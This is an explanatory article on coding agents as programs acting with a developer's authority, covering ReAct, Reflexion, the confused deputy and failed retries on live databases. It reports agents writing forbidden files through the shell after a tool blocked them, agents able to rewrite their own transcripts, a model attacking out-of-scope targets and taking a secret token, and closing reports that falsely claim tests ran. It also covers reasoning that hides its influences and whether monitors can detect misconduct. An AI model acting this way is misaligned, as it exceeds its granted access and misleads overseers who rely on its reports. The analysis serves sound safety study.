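# Coding agents as delegated actors: ReAct, Reflexion, CodeAct, SWE-agent and the risks of acting on live systems

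## What it means to let a program act with your authority

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It reads files, edits them and runs commands, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, which developers start from a terminal on an ordinary computer. The agent then usually has all the permissions of the person who started it. It is a delegated actor, meaning a program that acts with authority lent to it by a person or organisation. Computer security specialists have dealt with such programs since the 1970s, and much of what they worked out then still applies.

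Suppose a small web shop has a repository of 400 files, the folder that holds its source code and the history of every change, and one of its automated tests begins to fail. A developer opens a terminal on a laptop, starts a coding agent and asks it to repair the test. The request doesn't mention them, but the laptop also holds a key to the company's cloud account and a settings file that points to the production database, where real customers' orders are stored.

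### How text becomes action

A language model can't do anything to a laptop on its own. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function from a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state. The harness turns the model's text into action. It is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, executes its actions and returns the results.

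In the example, the harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next action. The context starts with standing instructions, a description of the available commands and the developer's request. The model then produces text that contains a command to run the tests. The harness extracts the command, runs it on the laptop and collects the output, which is called the observation. It adds the command and the observation to the context and calls the model again. The context now includes an error message with a line number, so the next command may well open the file that caused the error. This continues until the model produces a final answer instead of a command, or the harness reaches a limit.

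*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes this arrangement in notation that still fits. At step $t$ the context is $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ is an action. The agent follows a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given that context. The model's only information about this particular laptop is the text in $c_t$. If a command deletes a thousand rows and prints nothing, the observation is empty and the model has no sign that anything happened.

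### What a process inherits

When the harness starts a command, the laptop's operating system determines what the command may touch by the user account it runs under. Each file belongs to an account and has permissions that specify which accounts may read or change it. Each process, or running program, also belongs to an account and normally passes that account on to any process it starts. The developer's terminal, the harness, the test runner that the harness starts, and anything the tests start all run under the developer's account.

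A new process usually also gets a copy of its parent's environment variables, which are named pieces of text that programs use for settings. Developers often keep credentials in them, such as passwords, access keys and other secrets that prove a caller's identity to a remote system. Suppose the shop's developer has set up the terminal to load the cloud key into an environment variable. The harness inherits the key from the terminal, and the test runner inherits it from the harness, although nobody decided that the test runner should have it. The test runner can also reach the production database if the settings file points to it. The shop's code reads this file at start-up to find out which database to use. Perhaps the developer pointed it at production last week while investigating a customer's complaint and forgot to change it back. Any test that needs a database will then connect to production.

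Li and colleagues tested how far the sharing goes in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, using the same model in all three. Under every harness, a process could read the environment variables, including API keys, of another process run by the same user. When asked to read such a secret, the model printed it in five of five runs under Codex CLI and four of five under Claude Code, but under Gemini CLI it masked the secret every time before printing it. With so few runs and such an explicit request, these results don't show how often secrets would be exposed in everyday work. Li and colleagues attribute the masking to the model's behaviour rather than to a check in the harness, so developers have no guarantee that it will happen every time.

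Remote services, such as cloud providers, also treat a request with the developer's valid key as the developer's own, even when an agent sent it.

### Suggestions and actions

When a chat program proposes a code change, a person reads the proposal, copies it into a file and runs the tests. A bad suggestion wastes the time it takes to see that it is bad. An agent acts directly, so its action has already happened by the time anyone reads about it in the transcript.

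Suppose a model concludes that leftover data is causing a test to fail, and writes a command to empty the orders table before each test run. If the model only suggests the command, a developer might remember that the settings file points to the production database and decide not to run it. An agent that runs the command itself empties the production table, and could easily see the test pass afterward.

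In practice, the distinction between suggesting and acting is less clear. People paste suggested commands without reading them. A harness can also show an approval prompt, where a person allows or refuses a proposed action before it runs, and this makes the action more like a suggestion. The important difference is whether someone who knows the environment checks the action before it takes effect.

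Undoing the effect afterwards is hard. Li and colleagues point out that one task often mixes reversible steps, such as writing a file, with irreversible ones, such as sending an email. They add that agents don't run these steps in a transaction, which would ensure that either all of them take effect or none do. Some products offer checkpoints, but these rewind only the code and the conversation, not changes to a database table of orders.

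### Live and resettable environments

The consequences of an action therefore depend on the system it affects. Some of the best-known early research on agents used resettable environments, which are test systems that return to their starting state between attempts. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) ran an agent in 134 simulated, text-only household environments, with tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote itself a note and tried again from the initial state. Trial and error worked well here because each reset undid the agent's mistakes. Over 12 consecutive trials, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks.

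A live environment is a system in real use, whose state persists, is shared with others and cannot simply be reset. If the agent empties the orders table on Monday, Tuesday's attempt starts from an empty table. Customers and colleagues use the same table, so its contents can change between the agent's reading and its writing, and restoring the previous night's backup would erase today's orders. The credentials are also real, so the key on the laptop may let the agent start servers, delete storage and run up a bill, whereas a test system can use a dummy key that gives no access. Some of the effects fall on people who have no part in the work, such as a customer who receives a notice that her order is cancelled.

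The developer's laptop is partly resettable and partly live. Git, the version-control program that keeps the repository's history, can restore any version of a file that someone has committed, so the 400 source files are nearly resettable. Git cannot restore a file it never recorded, and many projects deliberately keep settings files with passwords out of it. The database and the cloud account are fully live. The analyst has to check each item the agent can reach, because the label "development machine" doesn't show which ones can be reset.

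### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its staff had installed a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had the license, so the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

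Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds fault with each. The compiler cannot refuse to write to every file in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse every file in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want to write there. Checking for the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and someone would have to add a check for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when someone else later granted the licence.

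Hardy wrote that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who invoked it and the licence, and had no way to keep them apart. "Confused deputy" now usually means a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone not entitled to it. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and declare whose authority it was using for a given request, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and authorise access to it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would have no ticket for them to give.

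Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, apply this analysis to coding agents, whose two masters are the person who installed the agent and whatever outside file or tool description it last retrieved. The analogy is close but not exact, because Hardy's compiler held two grants of authority, while a coding agent typically holds only the developer's. The outsider supplies only text, such as a comment in a downloaded package that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection). This makes the agent's case harder. Tymshare's programmers knew which of the compiler's two files served whom, so they could write code to switch between the two authorities. A model receives the developer's request and the outsider's comment as one run of text and, according to Li and colleagues, cannot tell them apart.

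The deputy misuses ambient authority, the permissions a program holds because of the account it runs under, whatever its task. The agent on the laptop can read the cloud key because its account can, though the key has nothing to do with fixing a failing test. This matters even when no outsider is involved, because a mistaken command runs with the same permissions as a malicious one.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

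Thirteen years before Hardy's article, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Two of them apply directly to agents.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody has misused a privilege. A developer cannot easily limit a coding agent to the files it needs, because nobody knows beforehand which of the 400 files contains the fault. The developer can still withhold the cloud key and the customers' orders, which the repair almost certainly does not require.

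Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority", which in turn requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The laptop's operating system does check each attempt to open a file, but the check passes because the developer's account is allowed to open it. A finer check has to come from the harness or some boundary around it, and can easily leave a gap. Gemini CLI's file-writing tool blocks writes outside the project folder, but its shell tool, which runs arbitrary commands, had no such check in the product's bypass mode. In all five runs in which Li and colleagues let a real model decide what to do, the model wrote the forbidden file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

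### The comparison with a human delegate

The agent is in many ways like a contractor whom the shop hires to repair the test and trusts with a key to the office. Both act on borrowed authority, under instructions that leave most things unsaid, and the shop still answers to its customers for the result. Saltzer and Schroeder count a use as unauthorised when it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information. By that definition, a contractor who reads the personnel files acts without authorisation even if the key opens the cabinet, and so does an agent that empties the orders table even if the operating system and the database permit every step.

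A contractor can have their own account on a company's systems, but Li and colleagues observe that a coding agent has no principal of its own. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence "the unit of accountability". The database log shows the developer's login whether the developer or the model chose the command. The agent's transcript might show which of them chose it, but Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode.

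The comparison with a contractor also fails because an agent has nothing to lose. A contractor who receives a strange instruction has reason to call and ask, since they may be blamed for the result. An agent may also stop and ask, if its training and instructions make that likely, but it has no blame to avoid. A contractor also knows that a note taped to the server is not from the boss, while an agent may mistake text it finds during a task for an instruction from its user.

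### From four designs to a million lines

Four research designs brought agents to this point in under two years. ReAct (October 2022) had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, with the result of each action added to its context. Reflexion (March 2023) had the model write down lessons from a failed attempt and use them in the next one. CodeAct (February 2024) let the model write its actions as executable code. SWE-agent (May 2024) gave the model an agent-computer interface, a set of commands and output formats designed to help it edit files, navigate repositories and run tests.

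The protections arrived more slowly. Li and colleagues searched present-day agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks. They judged 11 to be present with essentially the same meaning and 65 to be missing, and most of the missing ones were protections. These counts are informed estimates, because their experiments cover 25 of the 116 mechanisms and most of the other judgments rest on their own reading of documentation and design.

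Delegation has grown regardless. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude Code to translate Bun, a widely used program for running and testing JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 agents working at the peak. One agent wrote a piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. At their fastest, the agents produced about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than anyone could read, let alone approve. Sumner spent most of his time watching the output and changing the workflows' instructions when something went wrong. The change he merged added just over a million lines. He puts the price at about $165,000 and guesses that three engineers would have needed a year.

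About two minutes into the full translation, one agent ran a git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes in the folder, another ran the command that restores them, and then an agent ran one that discards them. An agent working alone in its own folder can do this without disturbing others, but these agents shared a folder and were disrupting one another's work. Sumner forbade such commands in the instructions. The work then went too slowly for him, so he divided it among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents in each. For the heavier tests, he found he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system cap memory and processor use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

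Sumner took part in the work he reports on, and he states at the top that he works at Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025. His figure of 19 regressions, all since fixed, covers only the known ones. Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than any public release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that the new code is already in use but is not evidence of its quality. The circumstances were also unusually favourable, unlike those of the web shop, which has one failing test and a laptop connected to its production database. Bun had a test suite with over a million checks that did not depend on the programming language, the agents worked on a separate branch on a rented server, and Sumner merged the code himself.

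An analyst deciding whether an agent may work on that laptop first examines how the agent operates: the loop that selects its actions, the notes it carries from one attempt to the next, what a single action can do, and the interface that sends commands and returns results. The analyst then lists what the agent can change under the developer's account, estimates what mistakes alone could do to those things, and traces how text from outsiders could steer the agent into changing them. The analyst chooses limits last, because judging a limit requires knowing what it has to stop.

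## Following the reason-and-act loop of ReAct

In a loop that only alternates commands and results, the model must go from a long context to its next command in a single step. Yao and colleagues saw that models struggle with this when the right command depends on several earlier observations. In one of their examples, an agent looked in a sink that held no pepper shaker and then kept issuing commands as if one were there.

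ReAct lets the model write down reasoning before it acts. The agent still follows the policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, but ReAct expands its action space from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible pieces of language. When the agent chooses a command from $\mathcal{A}$, the harness runs it and adds the result to the context. When the agent chooses a piece of text $\hat{a}_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$, which Yao and colleagues call a thought, the harness runs nothing and adds only the thought to the end of the context, giving $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$.

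A thought therefore changes the context but not the world. It matters because the model chooses its next command from the changed context. *Mathematical Framing for Different Agent Strategies* (2025) expresses the effect in terms of probabilities. In a simplified form, for one command $a$ and the thought $\ell$ that comes before it,

$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid c)\, P(a \mid c, \ell).$$

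The probability of a command is a sum over the thoughts the model might write before it. Each thought adds the probability that the model writes it, multiplied by the probability of the command given that thought. Writing thoughts helps if the model tends to write ones that make the right command more likely. It can also hurt, because a false but plausible thought may account for most of the probability of a bad command.

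### Four turns on the developer's laptop

In the web shop case, the user writes one sentence asking for a fix to the failing test for the order list, and everything after that comes from the model and the environment.

In the first turn, the model writes a thought that it should run the test to see the error, then a command to run it. The environment returns an error message showing that the test expected 1 order and found 48,213. In the second turn, the model writes a thought that the test may be counting the wrong thing, then a command to print the test file. The environment returns the file, which shows that the test places one order and then counts every row in the orders table.

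The model's third thought is that the table must already hold other rows, so it prints the settings file to find out which database the test uses. The environment returns a host name, a user name and a password. The file does not label the database as production. In the fourth turn, the model writes that the extra rows are left over from earlier test runs and that the table should be empty before the test starts. Its command deletes every row, and the environment returns the number of rows deleted.

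No observation supports the model's claim about leftover rows, but once the claim is in the context, it affects the next command just as the error message does. If the model had written that 48,212 is a lot of orders for a test database, it would more likely have checked the settings again or asked the developer next. The first turn also did some damage. The thought before it mentioned only looking at an error, but the settings file pointed to production, so running the test placed a fake order among the real ones.

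Yao and colleagues saw it as an advantage of the format that a reader can easily tell what the model supplied from what the environment returned. An analyst can use this separation to ask which observation each statement in a thought came from. The environment's text also needs scrutiny, because some of it may come from strangers, such as whoever wrote a downloaded package.

### The experiments of 2022

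Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and did not train it further for their main results. They gave it a prompt with one to six examples of people solving similar tasks and typing their thoughts between actions.

Two of the four benchmarks used Wikipedia. HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from more than one article, and Fever tests whether a model can tell if Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or has too little information. The other two required longer series of actions. ALFWorld is the simulated household that Shinn and colleagues later used for Reflexion, and WebShop is an imitation online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to find one that meets a written request. For comparison, the researchers tested an agent that only acted, by removing the thoughts from the same worked examples. On the Wikipedia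 tasks they also tested a model that only reasoned, by removing the actions and observations instead.

| Benchmark | Reasoning alone | Acting alone | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact answers (%) | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| Fever, correct verdicts (%) | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld, completed tasks, best of six prompts (%) | – | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop, purchases that met every requirement (%) | – | 30.1 | 40.0 |

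On the Wikipedia tasks the differences are small, and on HotpotQA the model did slightly better without looking anything up. Combinations of methods scored best on these tasks. The best one on HotpotQA reached 35.1% by starting with ReAct and, when ReAct found no answer within seven steps, taking a majority vote among reasoning-only attempts. The gains were larger on ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop's shopping tasks, where the agent had to keep track of what it had done. The 71% on ALFWorld came from the best of six prompts. ReAct averaged 57% across the six, and its worst prompt still reached 48%, above the best result for acting alone. On WebShop, human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time. All these scores are dated, since PaLM-540B is several generations old, but the design spread because of how the methods compared.

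Yao and colleagues also read 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, half from ReAct and half from reasoning alone, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Among ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including a frequent pattern in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions and did not get out of the loop. They suspected that this happened because the model always chose the most probable next token. In another 23%, the search returned nothing useful, and the model had trouble recovering. Most of the rest were correct answers in a form that did not match the answer key.

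In this sample, invented facts caused 56% of failures when the model used reasoning alone and none when it used ReAct. The loop's strength is that the model could check Wikipedia instead of relying on what it had learned in training. However, 6% of ReAct's correct answers came with invented facts or faulty reasoning, so a correct answer does not show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

### When the action space contains a shell

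None of these failures could hurt anyone. In their ethics statement, Yao and colleagues warned that a model connected to an outside environment might look up private information or take harmful actions. They limited their own models to Wikipedia and WebShop and kept dangerous actions out of the action space. The models could not edit Wikipedia or make real purchases.

The safety of ReAct's experiments depended partly on which actions the model could take and partly on the systems they acted on. In the Wikipedia tasks, the model could only search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer, so the worst an action could do was waste a step. In WebShop, the model could also buy things, which was harmless because the shop was simulated. If the buy command had been connected to a real shop and a real credit card, the model would have spent money.

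A coding agent usually has a shell that will run any command, so its action space $\mathcal{A}$ includes running the failing test, deleting the orders and using the cloud key to start fifty servers. There are too many possible commands to check one by one. The formalism is unchanged, but in 2022 the ReAct agent had zero probability of editing Wikipedia because it had no action for doing so. With a shell, the probability of deleting the orders is greater than zero, and every line added to the context can raise or lower it.

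Repetition also becomes more serious. Repeating a Wikipedia search seven times only wastes steps, but running the test seven times on the laptop places seven fake orders. Only thoughts stay harmless by definition, since the deletion command has no effect unless the harness receives it as an action.

### Whether the reasoning earned the gain

The gap between 71% and 45% in ALFWorld seems to show that reasoning between actions improves an agent's performance. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* by changing the worked examples in the prompt and rerunning the household tasks with four newer models.

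Verma and colleagues first moved all the thoughts in each example to the beginning, so that a complete plan came before the actions. GPT-4 rose from 23.3% to 43.3% and both versions of GPT-3.5 also improved, although scores should have fallen if the gain came from alternating thoughts and actions. Claude 3 Opus slipped from 56.6% to 50%. They also tried replacing the useful thoughts with generic encouragement to take a deep breath and work step by step. The three GPT models did about as well as before or better, but Claude 3 Opus fell to 30%, which suggests that the content of the thoughts can matter.

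The similarity of the examples to the task mattered far more. The original experiments always used examples of the same kind of task the model had to solve, such as heating an object. When both examples came from a different kind of household task, success fell to between 0 and 6.6% for all four models, although the rooms, the objects and most of the actions were the same. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", was enough to reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's success from 27.6% to 1.6%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating a similar example rather than reasoning about the task.

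This is strong evidence that the 2022 scores don't show a general ability to plan. It is weaker evidence about whether a thought guides the action after it, since the researchers changed the examples in the prompt, not the thoughts the model wrote during the task. Two of the models also played only 60 games each, so GPT-4's rise amounts to 12 more games won.

Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, a later, peer-reviewed version that adds WebShop and more models. They also point out that all the thoughts can be moved to the beginning only because ALFWorld does not change on its own. A production database changes while the agent works, so a plan written before the first command cannot account for an order that a customer places during the third.

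### From a prompt format to a trained habit

PaLM-540B wrote thoughts because its prompt contained examples written by people. Current models no longer need such examples. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn to produce a long internal chain of thought through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to good results. Such models usually request an action through a tool call, a structured message naming a tool and its arguments, so the harness does not have to find a command in prose. These changes remove much of the dependence on worked examples that Verma and colleagues criticised, though models may still fail at tasks unlike those in their training.

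The older format is still used in places. *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark for agents, instructs the model before every turn to explain what it observed, its hypothesis and its reason for the action, and only then to call a tool.

Some later systems also discard thoughts that ReAct would keep in the context for the rest of the task. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) note in *Computation, Not Memory* that the standard templates of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, two generations of openly available models from Alibaba, remove earlier reasoning from the prompt at each new turn. The model then sees only the action and its result. In ReAct's notation, the thought helps to choose $a_t$ but is missing from $c_{t+1}$.

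To find out how much this matters, Mouseli and Moayedi built a small file system in which an agent had to archive log files without touching any that were locked. Background events indicated that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was 1.4% to 2.3%, whether or not its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. In episodes twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

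Unlike in the household experiments, the content of the reasoning made a large difference here. On 400 saved decisions, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of its attempts without reasoning and in 6% with its own reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length left the rate at 47%. An accurate table of which files were locked lowered it only to 32%. Both the models and the task differ from those of 2024. The locks kept changing while the agent worked, which makes the task more like a live system than ALFWorld is, though it has only four files and both models are small.

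### Written reasoning as evidence

Suppose the developer discovers the empty orders table, opens the transcript and reads the thought about leftover rows. The thought looks like an explanation of the command, but it is one only if it influenced the command and left out nothing important. Yao and colleagues' claim that people could inspect the reasoning to understand "the decision basis of model actions" depends on the same conditions.

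A model's written reasoning can strongly influence its actions. Mouseli and Moayedi took pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and gave the model the reasoning it had written for the other history in the pair. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning, but it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning for the unlocked version. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 41 of 104. But swapping the reasoning had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B when the file's lock had changed during the task, so even these two related models depend on their reasoning to different degrees.

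Yao and colleagues also suggested that a person could correct an agent by editing its thoughts. Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments suggest that the edit would have to change the conclusion of the reasoning. When they changed only the statements about locks, the model's move changed in just one pair. A developer who deletes the sentence about leftover rows, but leaves the sentence that says to empty the table, may well lose the orders anyway. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result. Replacing the opening of the reasoning, or inserting a single suggested action, strongly changed the model's preferred action, but explicit facts about the environment did not always guide it. The preference usually settled around the middle of the reasoning, so some of the later reasoning may only justify a choice already made.

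Training can loosen the connection between an agent's reasoning and its actions. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse of two actions in ALFWorld. The original model followed it in 81.75% of 400 cases, and a model trained to evaluate alternative actions followed it in 28.25%. Most people would rather run the second model, but its ability to overrule a bad argument in its own context also makes its next command harder to predict from that argument.

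Omissions are a bigger problem for the analyst, because nothing in the text reveals them. Chen and colleagues planted hints to the answer in questions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that when the models used a hint, their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that the reasons an agent gives for using a tool may also be plausible justifications produced after the fact. The thought about leftover rows may still be true, but the developer can't rule out another influence, such as a comment in the test file, just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

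A model can also recognise a risk in its reasoning and still take the action. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking tasks with limits on what it was allowed to attack. According to OpenAI, in a group of runs that were more likely than most to break these limits, Astra considered the limits in every run and still often attacked targets outside them. The institute cautions that Astra also frequently considered whether the environment was simulated, and says it does not yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour.

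Newer models may make the reasoning even less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released with the model on 3 September, says that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of this evidence comes from adversarial tests, and in OpenAI's other evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness in its own product, and OpenAI calls for ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that outside safety experts fear other companies will extend Astra's architecture until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture is not why Astra has more control over its chain of thought.

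An analyst often doesn't need the reasoning. OpenAI compared monitors given only a model's reasoning with those given only its actions, and judged that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough on their own. In one of its simulated coding tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service, although nothing in the conversation permitted it to take the token. The commands alone show this. Reasoning is more useful when the actions are ambiguous, for instance when poor work could be an honest mistake or deliberate.

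In the web shop, the command shows the deletion, and the thought gives a possible explanation to check. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which studies agents that search for information, offers a way to check it. It tests separately whether each search follows from the preceding thought and whether each thought properly uses what the agent has just found. The deletion passes the equivalent of the first test because the command does what the thought proposed. It fails the second because nothing the agent had observed showed where the rows came from. A reader can see that failure in the transcript even if the thought was not the real cause of the command.

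Often there is little reasoning to check. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any of the model's thinking, typically in passages of about 40 characters, which suggests that they were summaries rather than the original text. Where long reasoning is available, people may not read it all. The 36 software engineers in *Useful but Unwieldy* (2026) valued it for checking an agent's work, but some found it so wordy or technical that they read it selectively or gave up.

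Many developers rely instead on the agent's closing message, which is a poorer record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that it covered about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and a closing message with four claims, so most omissions are unavoidable. But some of the claims were wrong. One agent said that all tests passed when it had never run a test, and another said that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository when the log contained no such command. The researchers don't estimate how common this is, because the model they used to check claims agreed poorly with their own reading. They found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its closing message tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

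They could establish all this because the harness recorded each tool call as it happened. On the shop's laptop, that log would include the deletion even if the agent reported only that the test now passes in its closing message. The developer should store the log where the developer's account cannot change it, since some agents can rewrite their own transcripts.

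## Checking what carries over between attempts in Reflexion

When a ReAct agent fails and starts again with an empty context, it has no information about the first attempt and may well repeat its mistakes. Reflexion gives the agent a short written lesson from the last attempt. The original design depends on the lesson being right and on the harness restoring everything else to its state before that attempt.

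Shinn and colleagues divide the work among three parts. The actor $M_a$ is an agent that works on the task, often in ReAct's loop. It leaves a trajectory $\tau_t$, the record of what it wrote, did and observed in trial $t$. The evaluator $M_e$ scores the trajectory, often just as success or failure. After a failure, the self-reflection model $M_{sr}$ reads the trajectory, the score and the existing memory, and writes a lesson $sr_t$ in ordinary language:

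$$r_t = M_e(\tau_t), \qquad sr_t = M_{sr}(\tau_t, r_t, mem).$$

The harness adds the lesson to the memory, which usually holds one to three entries, and resets the environment. The actor then begins the next trial with the memory in its context. This continues until the evaluator accepts a trajectory or the trials run out. The model's weights never change, so everything the agent has learned is in those entries.

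In one published example, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial it takes the mug from desk 1, goes to desk 2 and tries to switch on a lamp that isn't there. The lesson it draws is to find the lamp on desk 1 first and then look for the mug. In the second trial it goes to desk 1, picks up the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds. The agent had carried the mug away in the first trial, but the reset between trials put it back on desk 1.

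In Reflexion's simulated household experiments, trial $t$ starts from $(s_0, mem_t)$, where $s_0$ is the environment's original state. These experiments don't cover live systems, where trial $t$ starts from $(s_t, mem_t)$ and $s_t$ is the state left by earlier attempts and other users.

### A migration that stops halfway

Suppose another of the web shop's tests fails because new code treats prices as cents, but the database stores them in euros. The shop uses Django, a Python framework for websites, with a MySQL database. The agent writes a migration, a script that changes a database in steps. The first step multiplies every price by 100, the second creates a table of currencies, and the third requires every order to have a currency. The third step fails because some old orders have none.

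The agent might now write a good lesson about giving the old orders a currency before making the field compulsory. The second attempt would probably succeed in an environment that had been reset, but the production database still contains the new prices and the new table. Django records a migration as applied only when every step has succeeded, so the second attempt starts from the first step and multiplies the prices again. The live website still runs the old code and reads the numbers as euros, so a €20 mug costs €2,000 after the first attempt and €200,000 after the second.

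The second attempt then stops with an error message that the table already exists. Because the prices changed without any error, the next lesson tends to be about the table instead. If the agent learns to skip creating the table, its third attempt may finish, but every price will have been multiplied three times.

Django users have run into this error. Charette (2023), replying to a bug report about it in *Failed migration yields to unmigratable app*, wrote that Django can do little because MySQL doesn't support transactions for changes to a database's structure. Lupien, in *Update MySQL migration documentation for Mysql 8*, quotes Django's advice that after such a failure "you will have to manually unpick the changes". MySQL 8 introduced "atomic DDL", which makes single statements all-or-nothing but not whole migrations. The name was misleading enough that Klug asked for a clarification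 in *Adjust atomic DDL documentation to avoid ambiguity with MySQL 8+*.

Agents often repeat steps that have already taken effect. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied 13,988 recorded runs in AppWorld, a simulation in which agents write code to operate shopping, mail, payment and other apps. They found 1,897 cases in which a block of code failed after issuing at least one command to change data. In 70.6% of them, the agent rewrote the code and issued the same changes again.

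To measure the harm that followed, they replayed a sample of 200 such failures and compared the databases before and after. Of 143 cases with a confirmed partial change and a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery, and in all 30 the damage remained at the end of the run. Weighting the sample to represent all the failures gives an estimated harmful recovery rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The others deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the confirmed cases come from the shopping app, and most of the models are old or small, so the rate for a current coding agent could be quite different.

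A common protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and return the earlier result instead of acting twice. It works only if the agent reuses the same key when it retries. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, the model gpt-oss-20b kept generating new keys for the same operation, and the keys did not detectably reduce harm. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, found that OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused a valid key in 40 of 40 decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 when the prompt described an extra key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt described the same key as a "Candidate recovery key".

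Preventing duplicates still leaves the agent uncertain about what happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) dropped or delayed the responses to an agent's actions. Duplicate suppression reduced repeated effects from 66 of 100 trials to none, but the outcome remained ambiguous in every observed trial without a separate step to reconcile the agent's records with the target system. *UndoBench* (2026) distinguishes failures that come before a change, during it, and after it but before the confirmation arrives. A timeout can look the same in all three cases. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports substantially fewer duplicates when the agent checks the external system before it retries. For the shop, that means comparing the prices with a known price list before running the migration again.

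Good performance from a clean start does not reliably predict good performance on a second attempt. *Recovery-Bench* started agents in environments that failed attempts had left behind, with the records of those attempts in their context, and their performance differed markedly from their performance on fresh starts. OpenAI's GPT-5 was comparatively weak on the clean tasks but did significantly better on recovery. Letta (2025), the company behind the benchmark, attributes the difficulty of recovery to both the changed environment and the errors in the agent's context.

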